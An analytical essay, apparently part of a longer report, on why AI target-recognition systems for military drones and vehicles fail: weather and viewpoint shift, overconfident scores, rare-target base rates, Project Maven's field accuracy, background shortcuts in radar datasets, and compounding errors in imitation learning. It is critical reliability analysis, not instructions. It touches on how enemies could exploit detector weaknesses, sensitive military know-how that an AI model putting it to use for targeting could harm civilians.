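Adding weather to training images also helped drones that navigate without satellite positioning by comparing their camera view with satellite images. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) altered the lighting in 20 per cent of its training images and added fog, rain and snow to 20 per cent each. Across six weather conditions, the model estimated position and heading better than one trained on unaltered images. The lighting changes helped most, which the paper attributes to the large difference in brightness between drone and satellite pictures. Weather is probably the easiest shift to prepare for, because a program can add fog to an existing picture but cannot turn a side view of a launcher into a view from above.

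### Models trained on the whole internet

Given a picture and a question, a vision-language model answers in words. Measurements from 2026 show that a change of viewpoint can still affect these models, even though they have learned from enormous collections of internet images.

*RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026) tested models on drone images taken from several heights and camera angles. Averaged over eight tasks, all 12 representative models scored lower when the camera pointed straight down than when it was tilted 30 degrees downwards, and ten scored lower at the greatest heights than at the lowest. Even Astra, one of the strongest models tested, lost 15.81 points between the lowest and greatest heights and 11.76 between the two angles. Recognising the make and model of a vehicle from the air was even harder. The best of 30 models scored below 27 on a measure that combines the two.

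*UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026) offers an explanation for each loss:

- **Angle.** The part of the model that turns pictures into numbers learned mostly from frontal views. An oblique view from a drone produces unfamiliar numbers, and the next part of the model struggles to connect them with words.
- **Height.** The model cuts each picture into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, before it processes them. From high up, a whole vehicle may cover less than one square and blend into the road around it.
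- **Haze.** Fog or poor light weakens the visual evidence, and a model that gives more weight to text then falls back on what usually goes together in language. It may describe things that are not in the picture.

The last of these would worry me far more in a headquarters than in a research lab, because an analyst who asks about a foggy image is likely to name the thing they fear in the question.

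Sun, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Think from the Sky?*, also call these models brittle in high-altitude scenes, and add repetitive textures and ambiguous orientation to the list of causes. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) calls the aerial performance of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object the user names, unsatisfactory. These detectors learned mainly from ground-level pictures. None of this work tested a fielded weapon, but it suggests that a bigger general-purpose model is unlikely to remove the problem without a large amount of aerial training data.

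### Why confidence stays high

Simpson worried more about the Air Force program's confidence than about its accuracy. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but, in his words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". If he meant that its average confidence score was 0.9, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 65 percentage points.

Developers measure calibration, the match between a detector's confidence scores and its accuracy, by grouping detections by score and checking what share of each group is correct. The result holds only for the kind of images they tested. If the scores run too high, developers can rescale them using held-out images, but a correction based on clear-day images holds only for clear days.

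Confidence can stay high on a strange picture partly because of how many networks compute it. The last layer gives each category a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns these into shares that add up to 1:

share of category k = exp(raw score of k) ÷ sum of exp(raw score) over all categories

Suppose a clear picture of a missile gets raw scores of 4 for "missile", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "background". The share for "missile" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 0.94. If a blurred shape in the snow resembles nothing in the training data, all three raw scores might be low, such as 1, −2 and −3. The share for "missile" is still 0.94, because the formula uses only the differences between the scores. The operator sees the same number for both pictures, even though the second matches "missile" badly and only scores higher there because it matches the other two classes even worse.

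Some detectors avoid this arithmetic by scoring each category separately. But training still rewards them for correct answers on the training images, and nothing in it makes them give low scores to images unlike those. Raising the threshold will not reliably help, because it removes only low-scoring alerts. One response is separate software that tries to recognise unfamiliar input, which is discussed later with the other technical safeguards.

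An army cannot infer good calibration from good accuracy. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, analysed more than 500 models on five properties: accuracy on familiar data, robustness to distribution shift, resistance to deliberate manipulation, calibration, and the ability to flag unfamiliar input. The five were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset. A contract that specifies only accuracy therefore does little to ensure the other four. Some measures, including using more training data and combining several models, raised the overall score.

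### Project Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Project Maven, the US programme for finding objects in imagery, has the longest public record of moving between regions. Its first field trials were in Somalia, and accounts of the results differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

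Both could be true if they measure different things. If software finds eight of ten vehicles and also draws ten boxes around rocks and bushes, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but ten of its 18 detections are false. Manson's description fits this. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software was "picking up everything" and that analysts soon stopped using it. They later returned to it, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

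By 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly using the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that displays such detections alongside other intelligence. According to Bloomberg figures from that year, cited in DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts. The training data came mainly from deserts, and the success rate dropped elsewhere. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave the system a "C" at a 2024 conference, AFCEA reported.

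Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also thought the comparison unfair, because software can search far more territory than any analyst and pass on what it finds for checking. But the comparison may also make the software look better than it is when conditions change. Jatho and Kroll point to research in which models lost accuracy on new test sets built the same way as the old ones, while people did not.

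Manson gave The Wire China the most detailed public account of how Maven performed outside the desert. Once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks and could not pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. This made them useless for assessing damage after a strike, and an army relying on them might waste a second missile on a wreck.

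Detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans then brought in satellites, gathered new images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the algorithms. The scores began to recover. Manson does not define "accuracy" or "detection scores", so her figures can't be compared directly with the 60 per cent figure from 2024. Drops this large are still hard to explain by a change of definition.

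Retraining probably took between a few weeks and three months. Russia invaded in late February 2022, and Kraus writes that by May the corps had overcome some early technical difficulties and was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. A country whose ports or airfields are under attack in the first 48 hours of a war may not have as much time as Ukraine did. The Russians also made retraining unusually easy by leaving a long column of vehicles standing on a road, which provided excellent training images, but an enemy who has studied that episode will disperse and hide his tanks.

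More recent accuracy figures are missing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in June 2026, states that the system's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 and that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That number measures speed, and the analysis does not report how many of the detections behind those strikes were correct. Even a good result in Iran would be weak evidence of how Maven performs in jungle or snow, because much of the country is arid and resembles the places where the project began.

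A change of place can also cause errors in software that interprets behaviour. Holland Michel writes in Just Security that a system may treat people digging beside a road at night as a sign of insurgents planting a bomb. In some countries, road crews work at night because it is cooler. A sharper camera will not correct that mistake, because the system detects the men and the hole correctly but interprets them in a way that was reasonable somewhere else.

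Civilian researchers test for regional shift by keeping whole places out of the training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses a driving dataset in which Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv, and rain, sleet and snow appear only in the test set. The military could similarly train a system on all regions but one and test it on that one. Maven's move to the Philippines was in effect such a test, though it took place in the field.

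### When targets become rare

A detector can also fail when all the objects in view are familiar from its training data. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of other vehicles. These rates are invented too, and they stay constant throughout this example.

| Among 1,000 vehicles | Targets flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
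| 500 targets, 500 others | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10 targets, 990 others | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The first row might describe a supply track just behind the front, in an area civilians have left. The second could be a main road 40 kilometres further back. A crew that learned to trust the detector during a month at the front would be wrong to trust it on the road.

The same calculation is easier to reuse with odds. The system is 18 times as likely to flag a target as a non-target (90 ÷ 5), so an alert multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a target by 18. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or 15 per cent. For nine in ten alerts to be correct on the main road, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate fiftyfold, from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

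Shifts also compound. If snow on the main road reduced the detection rate to 30 per cent and doubled false positives to 10 per cent, an alert would only triple the odds, and about 3 per cent of alerts would be correct.

The Ukrainian executive said his model gave less than 5 per cent false responses during training, but the report of his remark does not say 5 per cent of what. If he meant 5 per cent of the vehicles that are not targets, the table applies, and his model could be excellent at the front and nearly useless behind it. He may instead have meant that 5 per cent of alerts were false, a figure that would hold only for the mix of vehicles in the training environment. In the first row of the table, the two readings give almost the same number, so a developer who tests on such a mix might not notice the difference. A third possibility is 5 per cent of video frames. At 30 frames a second,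 that would mean up to 90 false detections a minute, although software that follows an object from frame to frame would remove many of them.

Ukraine's archive probably makes this kind of error more likely, because non-target vehicles should be rarer in it than on almost any road in an inhabited area.

### How much Ukrainian footage would help in the Pacific

Ukraine has opened its archive to allies, some of whom are preparing for a different war. The United States wants drones that could help defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion. It expects jamming in such a war, so the drones would have to find targets without a pilot.

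Ukrainian footage shows mostly Russian equipment in fields, treelines and ruined villages. A drone over Taiwan and the waters around it would film almost entirely different things, including warships, landing craft, dense cities, forested mountains and Chinese vehicles that do not look like Russian ones. Maven's failure in the Philippines is the closest precedent, and it suggests that a detector trained only in Ukraine would be nearly useless over Taiwan on the first day.

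The footage could still be a useful starting point. A network that has learned from it how vehicles look from a moving drone, through infrared cameras and poor radio links, may need fewer local examples than one trained from scratch. Corso and colleagues found that fine-tuning, or training a large existing model further on a smaller set of relevant data, improved reliability overall. I expect the footage to help with land vehicles but only a little with ships, though nobody seems to have published a test.

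The US military has not relied on such transfer. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them, Manson told The Wire China. An algorithm from this effort recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson has also learned that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". A destroyer is relatively easy to recognise, because it is large and distinctive and has only water behind it.

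Fighting at sea reduces the danger to civilians from a weapon that misses its target, but not from software that picks the wrong vessel. Manson told Hendrix that people involved in these projects had said war at sea allows more risk, because a weapon that misses there hits water, while one that misses in a city hits civilians. But the waters around China are full of fishing boats and merchant ships. When targets are rare among so many other vessels, even a low error rate can produce many false positives, and each may have a crew of ten on board.

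### Known unknowns

Some of the drone boats have a single camera, and sea spray on the lens could make the algorithm lose track of the ship it was following. Engineers had gathered an enormous number of ship pictures before they ran into this problem, and a larger collection of clean pictures would not have revealed it.

In a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns", meaning that they are certain to occur but impossible to predict. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose 50 unusual conditions, such as spray on the lens or smoke from burning tyres, each occur in one flight in a thousand. A developer who makes 500 test flights has a 61 per cent chance of missing any given one. On average, about 30 of the 50 will go unseen in testing, and together these will turn up in roughly 3 per cent of wartime flights. The developer can be almost sure that surprises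 remain but cannot list them. Both the frequency and the error rate of these conditions are therefore missing from the formula for expected error.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* uses two examples to show why it matters whether a failure came up in testing. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm that he boasted could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In his own video, it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know about that error can watch for it. In the second example, which is hypothetical, an infrared sensor picks up several radiators close together and the software reports a group of people. If this error never came up in testing, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the report until after they have fired.

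## When a system learns the background instead of the target

A detector can fail in snow because its training data contain no snow, but it can also fail when the data are plentiful and cover every season. Suppose an army photographs its vehicles on a training ground where the tanks always stand on gravel and the trucks on grass. Gravel then predicts the label "tank" as well as the turret does, and nothing in the training procedure makes the detector rely on the turret instead. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object itself. If developers split the photographs at random into training and test sets, the tanks in the test set also stand on gravel, so a detector that relies on gravel still gets an excellent score. Taking ten times as many photographs on the same ground would not remove the shortcut.

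### The tank story

Lecturers have illustrated the problem for decades with a story about the US Army. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train a neural network on half the photographs, and it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tests it on new photographs, where it does no better than chance. Eventually somebody notices that the photographer took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

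Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the story about a neural network that learned the wrong feature of tank photographs, decade by decade, and concluded that it probably never happened. In the version Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the photographs with tanks were taken in sunshine and those of empty woods under cloud. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 2011 that the difference was in how two rolls of film were developed. In other versions, the network learns the angle of the shadows or has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. One man remembers hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons. No version can be traced to a report of an experiment. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, considered a widely reused set of images as the possible origin but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

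The nearest thing to a source for the tank story is a 2013 email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that found tanks in pictures. He recalled objecting that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone checked. Branwen suspects that the talk described a project at Philco-Ford. Engineers there were already interested in a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so Fredkin's objection may well have been wrong. The Army then classified the project's final reports, which would explain why nobody published a reply.

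In one real case, machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The resulting classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was identifying the classes by the bubbles rather than the insects.

Branwen still thinks the tank failure is unlikely with modern methods. Developers now vary the brightness of training images, and they usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million assorted photographs. Branwen also asks why people would keep retelling a fictional story if shortcuts routinely ruined real systems. Radar research partly answers that question.

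### Ten vehicles on grass

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition in radar images on MSTAR, a public collection that the US military recorded in the 1990s. It shows ten vehicles, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path into a picture and works at night and through cloud. Each picture shows a bright vehicle in the middle, a dark radar shadow behind it and the speckled echo of the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter. In the standard test, the radar looks down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images, and modern networks identify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

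*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that MSTAR covers three grasslands but that most of the public images come from a single location. This makes it surprising that the ground gives any information about the vehicle. Each vehicle probably stood on its own patch of grass, which the radar recorded from both angles, but the collection details that might settle this are not public.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and moisture of grass all change its echo. They measured how much brighter each vehicle was than its surroundings:

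signal-to-clutter ratio = 20 × log₁₀(mean brightness of the vehicle ÷ mean brightness of the clutter)

The ratio of a vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which is about 12 decibels when the vehicle is four times as bright, differed between vehicle types. The differences were similar in the training and test images, so the networks could use the ratio to identify the type. When the team rescaled the clutter to give every type a random ratio from the same narrow band, the networks relied on clutter less, but the largest ones still used its texture.

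Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, recounts that a German team warned of this problem in 2004 and 2005, and that in 2018 another group trained a network on background clutter alone and reached over 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network, training it on 128-by-128-pixel images with the central 96 by 96 pixels blanked out. Only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide remained, but the network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time.

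Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. It contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya ran the same controls on it. Each figure in the table below is the average of three training runs, and he tested each network on the same kind of picture it was trained on.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
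| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

More varied scenes therefore did not remove the shortcut. The official split may be partly responsible. It divides the images at random, 70 to 30, so near-identical views of the same parked vehicle probably appear in both sets, as neighbouring video frames do.

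In the last row, the network was trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil and tested on a factory, a city and a wood. Hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 points, which suggests that the network trained on whole images had relied on the background and made errors when the ground changed. But whole-image accuracy had fallen by 74 points, from 96.8 per cent on the training scenes, so the background seems to explain only a small part of the loss. The 8-point gain probably understates the background's effect, because the "vehicle only" pictures kept a square 80 pixels wide around vehicles that typically fill a box of 45 by 45, and about two thirds of such a square is ground.

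The evidence for Branwen's point about pretraining is mixed. Li and colleagues found that starting from a network trained on photographs made one of their models rely less on clutter. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a large model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It was as accurate as the other network on whole images and 4 to 6 points more accurate on background alone, so radar pretraining made the shortcut stronger. Shaya tested only one such model, and the paper is a single-author preprint, but its basic MSTAR result agrees with everything published before it.

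A viewing angle can also become a shortcut. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had them only at 15. On test images taken at 60 degrees, the network recognised those ten types 9 per cent of the time and assigned nearly nine in ten of their pictures to one of the other 30 types. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, the recognition rate was 22.4 per cent. The network had apparently learned to associate a steep view with the 30 types. If an army has a full set of pictures for common vehicles but only a few of a rare one, its system is likely to mistake the rare vehicle for a common one.

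### Equal scores, different cues

If the vehicle and the grass both predict the label, a network can score 98 per cent on the test by using either one or any mixture of the two, and the score does not show which it used. Engineers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the test do not determine which of many possible models training will produce.

Li and colleagues measured how much eight networks relied on the vehicle and on the background clutter. For each network, they compared the score for the correct vehicle with and without each region of the image, over every combination of the other regions, and averaged the differences. This average, called the Shapley value, measures the region's contribution to the score. AM-CNN classified 97.2 per cent of the test images correctly, with 53 per cent of the contribution coming from the vehicle and 27 per cent from the clutter.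 ConvNeXtTiny classified 98.2 per cent correctly, with 27 per cent coming from the vehicle and 50 per cent from the clutter. A buyer who went by the test score would choose ConvNeXtTiny, but most people would expect it to be the one that fails on different ground, though the team did not test that.

Those networks differ in design, but networks with the same design can also perform differently. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021), a paper sponsored by the US Defense Intelligence Agency's technology office, describes an experiment in which Google researchers produced fifty versions of one image-recognition model by the same training process. All fifty did well on the ordinary test, but their results varied widely on stress tests. Some that did well on pixelated images did badly on high-contrast ones.

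The ranking of the radar models also evidently depended on the details of training. When the scene changed, Shaya's photograph-trained network beat SARATR-X by 6 points, but in the dataset's official results SARATR-X was 3 points ahead. An army's routine retraining on the same data could therefore replace a model that relies on turrets with one that relies on grass, without changing the score.

### Ways to expose a shortcut

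An obvious way to check whether a system has learned the background is to hide the target and see whether the system still identifies it. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) ran this test on a network trained on whole MSTAR images. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 27 per cent when they blacked out the vehicle, and to 33 per cent when they blacked out only the background clutter, so the network evidently needed both.

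Part of such a fall may, however, come from the blacked-out patch itself, because the training images contained no such patches. The results for the ZIL truck show how hard these tests are to interpret. The network identified the truck from clutter alone 97 per cent of the time. It could be using the clutter as a shortcut, or, as Belloni and colleagues suggest, it may default to "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain. That default can't fully explain the results, because the score dropped to 34 per cent when they hid the clutter and left the truck visible.

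Shaya avoided the strange patches by training new networks on masked images. This shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but a network trained on whole images might not use that information. The mask can also reveal the type of vehicle. A tight outline around a bus has the shape of a bus, so Shaya used the same size of square for every vehicle. He also trained a network on the position of the square alone, and it scored 5.2 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, about twice chance.

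Another check is to keep the vehicle and change its background. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 per cent after they swapped the clutter in the test images. This is closer to what happens in the field, and it can be done on a network that is already trained. But the artificial join between the vehicle and its new background may cause errors, and the swap tests only the cue that the experimenter thought of, so a network that relies on the viewing angle or the sharpness of the image will still pass.

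Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes adding noise or a small square to skin and chest images, so that the mark appeared with one diagnosis in the training data but equally often with both in the test data. Researchers can use this method to see how readily a network learns a known cue and whether a remedy works, but not to find a cue that nobody suspects.

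Testing a network on pictures that somebody else took, at another place and time, can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess the cue. In the tank story, this test catches the fault. It does not identify the cause, because a new place also changes things that were never shortcuts, such as the angle and weather discussed earlier. It can also miss a shortcut that both collections share. If two armies each film enemy tanks mostly along treelines, a network that has learned treelines will do well on both sets. The separate collection therefore needs both tanks in unusual places and treelines without tanks.

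### When context is legitimate

People use surroundings to identify objects. An analyst who sees a grey smudge on a road takes it for a vehicle, but would take the same smudge in a lake for something else. As an invented example, suppose that one patch of road in 50 has a vehicle on it, compared with one patch of open country in 5,000, and that a patch with a vehicle is 200 times as likely to show a certain smudge as a patch without one. There is then about an 80 per cent chance that the smudge is a vehicle if it is on the road, and about a 4 per cent chance if it is in open country. Software that ignored the road would make more mistakes on average.

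People build roads for vehicles, so the link between the two will hold in the next country too. In MSTAR, a T-72 is linked to a certain patch of grass only because somebody parked it there. Some apparent background is also part of the target's own signal. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, and Belloni and colleagues note that these echoes carry information about the vehicle's height. It is legitimate for a network to use these echoes, and a mask that hides them will make the network look worse than it is.

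Even a well-founded link between background and target can fail in war, because the enemy can choose to break it. A crew that parks its tank in an orchard benefits from the 4 per cent. The road is also evidence only that a smudge is a vehicle, and almost no evidence that the vehicle is military. A treeline near the front may be decent evidence that a vehicle is military while the front stays where it is, but a detector that has learned this link will still apply it in the next district, where farmers park tractors under the trees.

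The hardest cues to judge are those people leave when they already suspect something. Branwen describes a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, since dermatologists tend to measure only the growths that worry them. As long as they keep doing so, the ruler is informative, and using it may not reduce accuracy in a clinic. But the software's output then partly reflects the doctor's opinion. Drone footage probably contains a similar cue, because crews zoom in on what they think is a target. A detector that has learned to associate close-ups with targets will tend to report a target when a crew zooms in, and a commander who treats its alert as independent confirmation will be counting the crew's suspicion twice.

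## Learning to drive and fly from human operators

A drone crew that zooms in on a suspicious vehicle biases a detector indirectly, through the images used to train it. In behaviour cloning, the operator's influence is direct because engineers train the system to copy what a person did in recorded situations. Skilled operators rarely get into trouble, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from it.

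### From a driver's hands to a policy

The recordings pair each camera frame with what the driver was doing at that moment, such as holding the wheel five degrees to the left. Engineers use the steering angle as the frame's label and train a network to predict it from the frame. The trained network is a policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action. To drive, the computer gives the policy the latest frame, carries out the steering it predicts, takes another frame and repeats. A steering error therefore changes which piece of road the next frame shows, whereas a detector's error on one photograph in a test set does not change the next photograph.

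Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built one of the first such systems in the late 1980s, partly with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van. It first learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, and if those roads curved less than the real one, the network steered poorly at sharp bends. It could instead learn from a person at the wheel, but Pomerleau warned in *ALVINN*, the paper that introduced the system, that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

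*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau produced such examples without asking anyone to drive badly. Software shifted each camera picture sideways to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be 0.25 to 1.75 metres left or right of its true position, and corrected the steering label for each. If the van seemed to be a metre too far right on a straight road, the label became a left turn.

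Long straight stretches caused a second problem, because the network learned to steer straight ahead and lost its ability to handle curves. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 pictures. Each time 15 new ones arrived, they replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. The random replacements also removed pictures recorded while the driver was steering badly. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not seen. It drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it reached a difficult intersection.

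Shifting the picture works on a road because the surface is nearly flat, so software can calculate what the camera would have seen from a metre away. In a wood, moving the camera a metre may reveal a ditch that a bush hid in the original picture. A shifted picture also cannot show a wheel spinning in mud.

The early ALVINN also had trouble at forks, where it could favour both branches at once and swing between them. A network that outputs a single steering angle may do worse. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass a tree by steering 10 degrees left and half by steering 10 degrees right. The single angle with the smallest average squared error is zero degrees, which leads into the tree.

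Footage from drone pilots is also hard to learn from because the people in it react to how the pilot flies. Kramer writes that Ukraine's strike videos show drivers swerving at the last moment and soldiers jumping aside or throwing things at the drone. A copied policy that approaches slightly differently from the original pilot will provoke other reactions, which the footage does not contain. Behaviour cloning also needs the pilot's stick movements, which video alone does not include.

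### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of copying an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound like this:

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

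T is the number of steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the copy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most T × ε. After a mistake, the vehicle may be somewhere the expert never went, where the training data give no guidance, and in the worst case every remaining step has the full cost of 1. At most T steps remain, so the extra cost is at most T × ε × T.

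With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, which is 20 seconds of driving at five decisions a second, the bound is 100² × 0.001, or 10 spoiled steps. A copy whose mistakes each spoiled only the step on which they happened would spoil 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, steps on average. A copy that never recovered from its first mistake would spoil about 4.9, because the first mistake usually comes partway through and spoils only that step and the ones after it. Both copies would score 99.9 per cent on held-out recordings of the expert, although the second would spoil nearly fifty times as many steps as the first.

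Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers train a first copy on the expert's runs and let it drive. They ask the expert what he would have done in each situation the copy reached, add those answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat. The new bound on the extra cost is roughly u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1 and the error rate is unchanged, the bound in the example is 0.1, ignoring constants.

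The improvement depends on u, which is small if the expert can steer back within a few steps. But if a single wrong action can drop the vehicle into a quarry, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The engineers also now measure the error rate on situations that the copy reaches, which are probably harder to learn, so 0.001 may be optimistic.

Ross and colleagues trained a program to copy a human expert in a racing game. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls off. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were very similar. With DAgger, the program stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, based on Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. Its copy often got stuck against an obstacle because the training data had no examples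 of how to get free.

In the racing game, a kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, but an army that uses DAgger on a real vehicle has to risk a crash by letting an unfinished system drive. A safety driver can take the wheel, but the vehicle then records the right action only from that moment, and the seconds before it may matter more. A driver can fill that gap by labeling the footage afterwards, though he then has to judge the steering from a screen, without feeling the vehicle slide.

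### Whether quadratic growth is inherent

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the worst-case penalty grows with the square of the number of steps partly because of how earlier work trained and analysed the copy. They analyse the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than an error rate per step. Under their assumptions, that chance depends on the number of demonstrations and the range of policies the developer considers, but not on the length of the run. If the guarantee limits the chance to 10 per cent for runs of 100 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the penalty, the worst-case penalty is 10. With the same number of demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, the limit stays at 10 per cent and the worst-case penalty rises tenfold to 100, whereas the older formula with a fixed error rate would give a hundredfold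 increase.

The result requires the expert's own rule to be among the policies the learner can choose from, and it requires training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to something the expert did. The simplest case also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, which human drivers don't, as the tree example shows. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can return unless there is a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. They found no growth with length in tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but they expect that cloning will sometimes be unstable in practice and that consulting the expert will help.

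Steering raises another objection, because an angle can take any value and a copy of the operator will almost never match it exactly. The outcome then depends on whether these small differences shrink or grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. For example, a hypothetical deviation of 1 centimetre that grew by 5 per cent per step would reach 1.3 metres after 100 steps. The differences grow because the vehicle and the imperfect copy form a loop in which each amplifies the other's error.

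According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), no change to the learning procedure alone can rule this out. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* found early signs that more complex policies may avoid the problem, and showed that expert data with good coverage prevents it. Pomerleau's shifted pictures were an easy way to get some of that coverage.

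### Inferring passable ground from tracks

Many off-road vehicles copy people less directly and leave the steering to a planner. Their software learns from recorded tracks which ground is passable, and the planner chooses a route over it. Like the roughness labels described earlier, the "passable" labels come from the vehicle's own path and cover only the ground it crossed. *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (2023) points out that some of them may also be wrong. If an object such as a bush stood between the camera and the track, the track's label may be assigned to that object.

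For *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues assembled what they believe is the off-road navigation dataset with the widest geographic coverage. It pairs satellite images and aerial laser scans of 1,244 square kilometres with 1,130 kilometres of driving tracks that people had uploaded to a public map. If each track were 3 metres wide, the tracks would cover about 0.3 per cent of the area.

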